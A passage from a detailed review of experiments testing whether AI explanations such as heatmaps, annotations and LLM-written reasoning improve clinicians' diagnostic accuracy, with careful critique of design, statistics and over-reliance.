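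Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI by 17.52%. Both increases were statistically significant, but the percentages make them sound larger than they were. On scales from 1 to 10, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3% to 4% each. The published percentages are probably averages of the percentage change on each image. This method inflates the average because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

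Clinicians trusted the AI far more when it agreed with them (an average rating of 7.55) than when it did not (4.8). When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher if the AI had named the same signs as the clinician (a correlation of 0.23). But trust was almost the same whether the system reported strong evidence (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96), although weak evidence should have made clinicians more careful. These ratings seem to reflect how familiar the AI's reasoning looked more than how reliable it was.

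Clinicians with more experience of dermatoscopes gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used one were the most accurate group when they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), lay people in skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues also showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

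### The order of the phases

Every clinician saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation before seeing it with one. By the third phase, they had already diagnosed each lesion twice and seen the AI's answer. Practice may have made them more accurate and confident, or boredom may have made them careless.

The clinicians saw the explained advice after the plain advice, so the 0.9-point difference combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of doing the task again. If practice added 0.9 points, the explanation had no effect. If tiredness subtracted 2 points, the explanation added 2.9. Researchers can solve this problem by having a random half of the clinicians see the explained advice first. In that half, repeating the task affects the results for plain advice instead, so averaging the difference between explained and plain advice over both halves cancels the effect of repetition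 and leaves the effect of the explanation.

The third phase also introduced a training video and the notes on strength of evidence, so this experiment cannot separate any effects of the named signs, the outlines, the notes and the video.

### The eye-tracking experiment

The same research group obtained a more favourable result a year later in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well. The 2.8-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22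 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used the dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations helped this time:

- The dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas in the earlier experiment they also rated their confidence and trust.
- The new model was more accurate, at 86.5% on its internal test images, because its training also included images without marked signs.
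- The system showed only the explanation it was most confident about, which was easier to take in and more likely to be right.

The third reason is the most useful to designers, but the experiment did not test it separately. The second is less reassuring than it sounds. Both phases used the same model, so its accuracy alone cannot explain why results were better with explanations. Accuracy could still account for the improvement if explanations made dermatologists more likely to follow the AI, because following it helps more when it is usually right. Agreement did rise a little, from 644 to 658 of the 753 readings in the eye-tracking analysis. Overall accuracy does not measure whether the dermatologists also became better at telling good advice from bad.

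The difference between gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points could also be due to chance, because the uncertainty around both results is large.

All the dermatologists again saw the plain diagnosis first. Chanda and colleagues cite studies showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The dermatologists are therefore unlikely to have improved by remembering particular moles, but they could still have improved through practice at the task.

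Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement evidently prompted a closer look, but the counts may have been higher with explanations partly because there was more on the screen to look at. Eye movements cannot show whether a dermatologist was checking the AI's reasons or just reading them.

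### Breast ultrasound with increasing detail

More explanation is not necessarily better. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked through ten images alone and then ten in each of four conditions, always in this order:

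1. the AI's diagnosis
2. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes
3. the same, with the suspected tumour's location marked
4. the same, with areas of high and low confidence within the marked location.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports results on mental demand and stress. The two papers match in the number of clinicians, their average age and the procedure, so they almost certainly describe one experiment and should not count as independent evidence. The table compares each level of detail with the plain diagnosis. Asterisks mark changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

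| | Probabilities | Location added | Confidence areas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.5 | −7.3* | −6.8* |
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.15 |
| Ease of understanding (five-point scale) | −0.29 | −0.11 | −0.46* |
| Mental demand (five-point scale) | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Stress (five-point scale) | +0.21 | +0.39* | +0.21 |

Clinicians were more accurate with any of the four versions of the AI than without it. Their accuracy was about 74% when the AI gave only a diagnosis. Marking the tumour's location as well reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points but did not reduce trust, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the drop. The most detailed version took longer to use.

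It is too early to conclude that showing a tumour's location harms diagnosis. With ten images per condition, a 7-point drop is less than one image per clinician. Accuracy could have fallen that much if the AI was wrong on one more image in the later sets, or if those images were slightly harder. Clinicians also saw the detailed explanations last, after reading 30 images.

The response format makes the result harder to interpret. In the AI conditions, clinicians rated how far they agreed with the AI and chose their own diagnosis only if the rating was below neutral. Ratings above neutral counted as accepting the AI's answer. The experiment therefore did not record what clinicians thought before they saw the advice, and it made agreeing easier than disagreeing.

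The later paper also examines the AI's stated confidence, which it classes as high when the most likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 90%. Low confidence made clinicians trust the advice less, agree with it less and take longer, which is a sensible response. In the melanoma experiment, by contrast, notes about weak evidence had no effect on trust, perhaps because a phrase is easier to overlook than a percentage.

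The claim about high confidence is much weaker. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that displaying high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but their results show a rise in trust that could be due to chance. They also report that high confidence reduced accuracy by a statistically significant 1.5 points, while low confidence reduced it by 8.7 points, which was not significant. In the same experiment, an effect almost six times as large would normally be more likely to be significant, so the figures may contain an error. Until somebody resolves this, they are poor evidence that displaying high confidence causes over-reliance.

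### Lung, prostate and tissue samples

*Proto-Caps* presents a model for diagnosing lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancerous. The model scores a nodule's visible attributes and matches them to prototypes. Six radiologists diagnosed nodules with the model's prediction alone, with attribute scores added, or with both scores and prototypes. Explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the prediction was correct, but tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. The radiologists said that the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they found them persuasive.

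Six radiologists are too few to settle the matter, but a larger experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues had a similar result. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The experiment compared separate groups of radiologists, which avoids the problem of a fixed order. But its explanations were designed by hand, so it tested how radiologists respond to this kind of display, not how well any real explanation method works.

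Studies of prostate MRI offer some support for explaining model outputs in clinical terms. Ud Din and colleagues review two studies, each with ten radiologists, in which post hoc heatmaps and similar methods did not improve lesion detection. The radiologists complained that the highlighted locations were inaccurate. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts and scored lesions more accurately. The studies also differed in design, so the concepts may not be the reason for the better result.

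Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, presented the AI's advice and its explanation separately in each case. Ten British radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread. They recorded a stage, saw an AI recommendation and could revise the stage, then saw an explanation and could revise it again. Each radiologist did this for three patients, with a heatmap for one, a plot of features for another and a decision tree for the third. The researchers had deliberately altered one of the three recommendations so that the radiologist would disagree with it.

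Only one staging decision changed after an explanation. Yet the radiologists said they would be more willing to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than a black box, with median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5. Explanations can evidently make a system more acceptable without changing what doctors do with it. The explanations appeared only after the radiologist had considered the case twice, and they might have had more influence if they had appeared with the recommendation.

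These explanations were also unusually good. A consultant radiologist helped produce them from real reports, without using a model. Baskerville and colleagues chose this approach so that technical errors would not distort the comparison, but clinicians using a real system would have to deal with such errors.

Much of the research on tissue samples collects only ratings of the explanations. In *HiGATE*, five pathologists rated explanations of 150 small tissue images for diagnostic relevance. The new method scored 4.1 out of 5, and Grad-CAM scored 2.6. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* evaluated the usefulness and acceptance of five gradient-based methods for grading prostate cancer. Such ratings can help a developer choose between displays, but they don't measure whether explanations help pathologists grade cancer more accurately, and the breast ultrasound results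 are a reason not to assume that they do.

### Test images and real patients

A test set of 14 to 16 images gives researchers few chances to observe over-reliance. A system that is right 81% of the time makes about three mistakes in 15 images, so researchers see each clinician respond to wrong advice only about three times. They could include more wrong predictions, as Baskerville and colleagues did, but clinicians who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

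The share of cancers is also unrealistic. Suppose a system recognises 81% of melanomas and 81% of harmless moles. If half of the lesions are melanomas, as in both melanoma experiments, its melanoma diagnoses are right 81% of the time. If only 5% are melanomas, they are right about 18% of the time. An explanation that makes doctors accept more melanoma diagnoses could therefore look helpful in the experiment but lead to many unnecessary operations in a clinic. With the same 5%, the system's diagnoses of harmless moles would be right about 99% of the time, so accepting them would be safer than the experiment suggests.

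Both experiments also used only lesions that a biopsy had confirmed, which leaves out the many moles that no doctor would remove. The dermatologists had only a picture, so they could not ask whether the mole had changed, compare it with the patient's other moles or arrange another appointment.

Accuracy scores also don't always reflect how the patient would have been treated. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", where a nevus is an ordinary mole. Chanda and colleagues counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who called a melanoma a nevus but chose to remove it therefore scored the same as one who left it in place, although only the removed melanoma would have gone to a pathologist.

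Nobody in these experiments had to justify a missed cancer to a patient or a licensing body. Doctors who expect to answer for a mistake might check an explanation more carefully, or they might follow the AI because disagreeing with it would be harder to defend. Studies of real patients can capture these pressures, but to isolate the effect of explanations, they must also compare AI support with and without explanations. The Swedish mammography trial did not do this, because it compared screening with and without AI support.

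## Experiments on X-rays, scans and urgent decisions

Each clinician in the melanoma experiments saw only a few wrong predictions, too few to show how people respond to a model with a serious fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built faulty models for *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They also gave clinicians each patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results as well as a chest X-ray.

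### A pneumonia score that measured age

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer work properly. For each patient, they assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. The Hospitalist reports that the first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The predictions came with heatmaps for 226 randomly chosen clinicians and without them for the other 231. Using separate groups avoids the main weakness of the melanoma experiments, where everyone saw the explained advice last.

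Some predictions came from standard models trained to make reasonably accurate diagnoses, and others came from models with a built-in bias. For one biased model, the researchers trained a network to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got a high pneumonia score whether or not they had the disease. *An Exploratory Study* mentions obesity as another bias.

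Without AI, the clinicians were right in about 73% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A drop of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake in every nine assessments, or one for every three patients. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (the table differs slightly because of rounding), which was not statistically significant. With the standard models, the heatmaps' advantage between the same two groups was only 1.5 points, which could well be chance too.

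Most of the harm was a loss of specificity, because clinicians who accepted the biased models' false positives diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. An 85-year-old, for example, could be misdiagnosed with pneumonia and given unnecessary antibiotics.

These figures give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a model misleads clinicians as badly as the biased models for a share *q* of patients and helps as much as the standard models for the rest. Without heatmaps, the average change in accuracy would be 2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 20%, or one patient in five.

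### Why the heatmaps did not expose the bias

The heatmaps accurately showed what the models relied on, so unfaithful explanations were not the problem. For the model that predicted age, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these heatmaps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. In one example that the University of Michigan published, the patient did not have pneumonia and the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia.

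Clinicians could benefit only if they noticed that the bright areas were in the wrong place, realised that the model was not responding to lung disease, and disregarded the score. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had little reason to look for a fault. The score would not have made them suspicious either, because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis in an 85-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

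The researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training with heatmaps, or that text might work better than images. A note that the score depends mainly on the bones would be hard to misread, but someone would first have to discover that the model relied on them, and a developer who knew that would do better to withdraw the model than to add the note.

The experiment was a web survey whose participants were younger than average, and specialists in reading images might have understood the heatmaps better. But the fault was unusually easy to see. A real model is more likely to use both genuine signs of disease and a shortcut, so its heatmap would look partly right.

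### Boxes and comparison images

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the form of an explanation matters. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two.

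Some of the doctors got local explanations, which concern a single prediction. These were boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others got global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. These showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the system had found it similar to the patient's. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

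| | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, boxes clearly led to better diagnoses. The difference when it was wrong could be due to chance, though with two such cases per doctor, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. About three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation came with it. Some of these doctors would have made the same mistake without the advice, but the experiment cannot show how many because none of them recorded a diagnosis before seeing it.

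If both differences are real, boxes do 7.5 points better than the other explanation when the AI is right and 2.5 points worse when it is wrong. They are therefore the better choice if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, as any system worth using would be. But every doctor got one of the two explanations, so the experiment does not show that boxes are better than a diagnosis with no explanation.

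Doctors also accepted advice faster when it came with a box. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification, and found more of it with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. A box marks where to look, but a doctor given a comparison image has to work out how the two X-rays are alike. The doctors seemed unaware of the effect. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, and were not significantly more confident in their diagnoses.

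When the AI was right, the benefit of boxes also depended on the doctor's specialty and the system's stated confidence. Boxes helped radiologists only when that confidence was low (65% to 79%) and other doctors only when it was high (80% to 94%). The researchers drew tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so it is unclear whether doctors responded to the percentage or to how tight the box was. Perhaps a loose box is enough for a radiologist, while other doctors need a precise one.

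### Who gains from annotations

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared the same advice with and without a mark on the image. Radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays. The researchers excluded two of these from the analysis because one showed a healthy patient, so there was nothing to mark, and the other lost its mark through a technical fault.

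The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among internal and emergency doctors and by 3.4% among radiologists. Only the first improvement was statistically significant, which is why the paper's title mentions only non-experts. But the two improvements are not very different, and the main statistical model does not test the difference between them. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

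A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct, so a mark on the X-ray would have raised accuracy whether it helped doctors understand the image or merely made them more likely to follow the advice.

Another result suggests that obedience played some part. The researchers told participants that some of the advice came from an AI system and some from an experienced radiologist. Overall, doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. The label contains no medical information, so the most likely reason is that they followed that advice more often.

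### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

Nicolson and colleagues did include wrong advice in their experiment. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages. The model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. With explanations, it fell by only a further 1.4 days, which could be due to chance.

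The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy every estimate. They needed help partly because none of them had trained to judge age by eye, since sonographers take measurements at work.

Individual clinicians reacted very differently:

- One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them.
- Another went from 97% to 69%.
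- Two agreed with it every time at both stages.

Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict which clinicians benefit, including age, clinical experience and attitude to AI, and found none. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had improved more (a correlation of 0.74), but this result comes from only ten people and is one of many associations the researchers tested.

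Seeing the explanations did not increase the clinicians' trust in the model, although their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. By the end of the study, their average rating of how comfortable they would be using such a system at work had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5. Some found the explanations confusing, or noticed that the model treated age differently than a clinician would. Explanations did make AI more acceptable in the lung cancer experiment by Baskerville and colleagues, but a radiologist had helped to produce them. Explanations taken from a real model may be less reassuring, which is reasonable if the model works in an unfamiliar way.

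### Bleeding in the brain

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, so doctors need to read head CT scans quickly. The largest experiment on AI advice with explanations for this task took place in 2023. The preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) described the experiment before it appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. The 125 participants came from ten countries; 50 were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors or medical trainees.

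Each participant read 50 scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, so practice and tiredness should not favour the annotated advice. The AI was correct on 80% of the scans, so each participant saw ten wrong predictions, far more than in the melanoma experiments.

Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A clinician who diagnoses 80% of scans correctly unaided would then get about 88% right (the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 7.36 to 1).

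This is a large improvement, but the figure covers only the scans where the AI was right and compares annotated advice with no AI, so much of the gain may come from the prediction itself. The annotations also reduced under-reliance, which is better evidence of their value, and the benefits were clearest on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Participants, particularly the non-radiologists, found annotated advice more useful than plain advice, but they were not significantly faster with it than without AI.

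The study's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This must depend partly on how often the AI is right, because clinicians had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. A clinician who rejected 15% of correct advice and accepted 50% of wrong advice would wrongly reject advice six times and wrongly accept it five times, despite being much worse at handling wrong advice. If the AI were right on only 35 of the 50 scans, the same clinician would wrongly reject advice about five times and wrongly accept it seven or eight times.

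Under-reliance seems common among radiologists who use such tools at work. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 51% of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own reading, but only 3% agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. An AI tool can do little to correct doctors' mistakes if they trust it only when it agrees with them.

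In a British experiment, Novak (2026) tested qER, a commercial program that marks suspected abnormalities on head scans with an overlay. Fifteen emergency clinicians, ten radiologists and five radiographers read 150 scans without the program and again with it at least two weeks later. With qER they found 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. In a department where 10% of scans show a critical abnormality, these changes would mean about seven more patients correctly identified and 50 more false alarms per 1,000 scans. The experiment did not test the program's findings without the overlay, so the overlay's own effect is unknown.

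### Explanations when time is short

Most of these experiments showed the explanation automatically, but doctors who have to open it themselves may not bother. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), nearly half of the participants never opened an explanation, and only four opened more than half of those available. When they opened one, they looked at it for about four seconds. The paper attributes this to the time pressure of pathology work. Four seconds may be enough to see where a box is, but probably not to check whether the model had a good reason for putting it there.

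Kraft and colleagues tested whether explanations work better when users see them later. Eight professionals marked brief arousals from sleep in overnight recordings, which doctors use to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. An AI helped them either from the start or as a check after they had scored the recording alone. Its help was either plain or transparent, and the transparent version showed which signals had led to a detection, the model's confidence and the threshold for reporting an arousal.

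Using transparent help as a later check improved the median accuracy of the marked events by about 30% compared with plain help. It also took longer, and most of the eight participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

The result is promising for work that can wait, although only eight people took part. They were scored against the same reference standard the AI had learned from, so agreeing with the AI would tend to produce a good score. The confidence figures may also have helped more than the display of signals.

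Another experiment tested bar charts of risk factors, which are closer to what triage software can offer than marks on a scan. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery. They made each decision before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. The advice came as the result alone, with a SHAP chart, or with an explanation in clinical terms, and the researchers varied the order in which participants saw the three versions.

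Clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with the clinical explanation than with the SHAP chart or no explanation. One likely reason is that clinicians need some training to read a SHAP chart. A clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and another participant wanted the chart to include normal ranges.

But acceptance only measures reliance. If the AI recommends too much blood, a clinical explanation that makes surgeons accept the advice will lead to more unnecessary blood products. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment choices worse. To show that clinical explanations improve decisions about blood, researchers would have to compare surgeons' acceptance of good and bad recommendations.

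Nagendran and colleagues studied how AI advice affected intensive care doctors' prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. This contradicts the result from the ten ultrasound clinicians and is another reason not to choose an explanation by asking doctors which they find useful.

### Triage itself

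None of these experiments gave triage nurses the same recommended urgency level with and without an explanation. They involved decisions about blood before surgery, intensive care decisions about patients already admitted to hospital, and brain scans that had already been ordered. Studies of triage systems in hospital use can show how the software works as a whole, but not what its explanations contribute unless some nurses see the recommendations without them.

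The research on medical images is only slightly stronger. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to three types of explanation, but the participants were not experts.

Applying the results to triage therefore takes some guesswork. A triage nurse works from a short list of facts and can see the patient. Suppose the software recommends level 3, a middling priority, and gives normal pulse, blood pressure and temperature as the reasons. If clinical explanations increase acceptance here too, a nurse might agree even though the patient is grey and sweating. But the same explanation could also help the nurse realise that the software wasn't given the patient's appearance, and choose level 2.

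An experiment could find out which happens more often. Nurses would assign a level, see the software's recommendation, randomly shown with or without an explanation, and then assign a final level. The cases would need to include patients whom the software rated too low as well as too high, because rating a patient too low can leave someone dangerously ill in the waiting room. Reading time would also matter, because ten seconds per patient adds ten minutes for every 60 patients, and during a rush everyone in the queue waits longer.

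### Who benefits, and when

Explanations are most likely to help clinicians who are working outside their specialty, are using a model more accurate than they are, and can understand the explanation at a glance. A mark on an X-ray therefore suits an emergency doctor. Specialists may also benefit, but mainly on difficult cases.

The melanoma results do not fit this pattern neatly, because clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope performed worse when the system added explanations. The type of explanation could account for this. A doctor can follow a box on an X-ray just by looking there, but has to recognise dermatoscopic signs to make use of a list of them. If so, a hospital should choose explanations that suit what its staff already know and test them on those staff, since even experience did not predict which of the ultrasound clinicians would improve.

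These benefits come mostly from clinicians following correct advice more often. No experiment on X-rays or scans has clearly shown that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, and Jabbour's participants failed to reject it even when heatmaps pointed at the wrong part of the body. Hospitals therefore should not rely on clinicians to notice a biased model while treating patients. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find such models before anyone uses them on patients.

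## Experiments with explanations written by language models

After clinicians failed to act on heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs, Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than images. A doctor looking at a heatmap has to work out why a region mattered, whereas a language model can write that a mole is suspicious because its border is irregular. The doctor can then check the claim by looking at the border.

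The same sentence could also mislead. Xu and colleagues argue that a fluent explanation takes less effort to accept than a heatmap takes to interpret, and that mentioning an irregular border can make people see an ambiguous border as irregular. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* adds that step-by-step text resembles a person thinking, which can make a program seem competent enough to defer to. The paper recommends that people stop asking models to explain their outputs, based on argument and earlier research rather than a new experiment. The tests described earlier also found that even a medically sound explanation may not reflect what drove the model's answer.

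### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from options. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

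- a short answer, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, with a brief justification for each
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. In the table, agreement with the list means agreement with its first diagnosis.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
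| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Agreement: right diagnosis, sound reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Agreement: right diagnosis, faulty reasons | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Agreement: wrong diagnosis, sound reasons | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Agreement: wrong diagnosis, faulty reasons | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

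However, the groups received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. When it gave a list, it put the right diagnosis first in 13. If none of the radiologists would have solved a particular case alone, but 90% would follow the right answer, one extra right answer from GPT-4 would raise their average accuracy by 4.5 points. Better advice could therefore account for more than half of the advantage over the short answer and all of the advantage over the list.

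Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences in several ways, with mixed results:

- When they accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct, the reasoning group stayed ahead. Its odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times those of the short-answer group.
- When they used only cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.
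- When they adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the advantage over the short answer shrank to 2.5 points.

The comparison on matched cases is the most direct, but it leaves out the cases where AI advice made the most difference. Adjusting for time and length may remove part of a real effect, because reasoning is longer and takes time to read. The reasoning may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

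Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. The agreement figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists agreed with about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or the short answer. They also agreed with 94% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, which suggests that they judged the diagnosis more than the argument for it.

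The list of five diagnoses did badly, although it might seem to encourage doctors to think more broadly. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and others in her liver. The step-by-step answer gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and omitted melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

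GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better on average by copying it. The experiment used a version from early 2024. A more accurate model would leave doctors fewer errors to catch, and Spitzer and colleagues think a list might then work better.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues showed 623 lay people 12 photographs of moles each, half of them melanomas, and asked whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. For every participant, the AI was right about ten moles and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

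| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the published figures for written explanations as about 13% and 21%.

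Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised users' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If users kept responding this way, the explanations would do more harm than good if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The differences in users' overall accuracy between the four displays could be due to chance, but written explanations made users' accuracy depend significantly more on whether the AI was right.

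The AI mainly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for melanomas. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points across all four displays. Overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points and half of the images were melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point.

People also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, even poorly rated ones improved accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heatmap did. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations, was told to give a short list of reasons and only criteria it was certain of, which probably contributed to this. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have made the text sound more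 confident.

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and about 21 percentage points more often with it. The prediction alone gave the largest gain, 25.8 points, and written explanations gave the smallest, 17.7. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that explanations made physicians less accurate.

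The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to bad advice. But if the physicians' unaided accuracy was also about 11.5% on the images the AI got wrong, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered it by at most about 11.5 percentage points. Lay people's unaided accuracy was about 70%, so it could have dropped much more.

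A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct diagnoses only when the AI was right. However, this measure also counts students who ignored the AI and typed a different wrong diagnosis. It therefore partly reflects skill, as does the finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

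A clearer benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 when physicians worked without AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Before or after a first judgement

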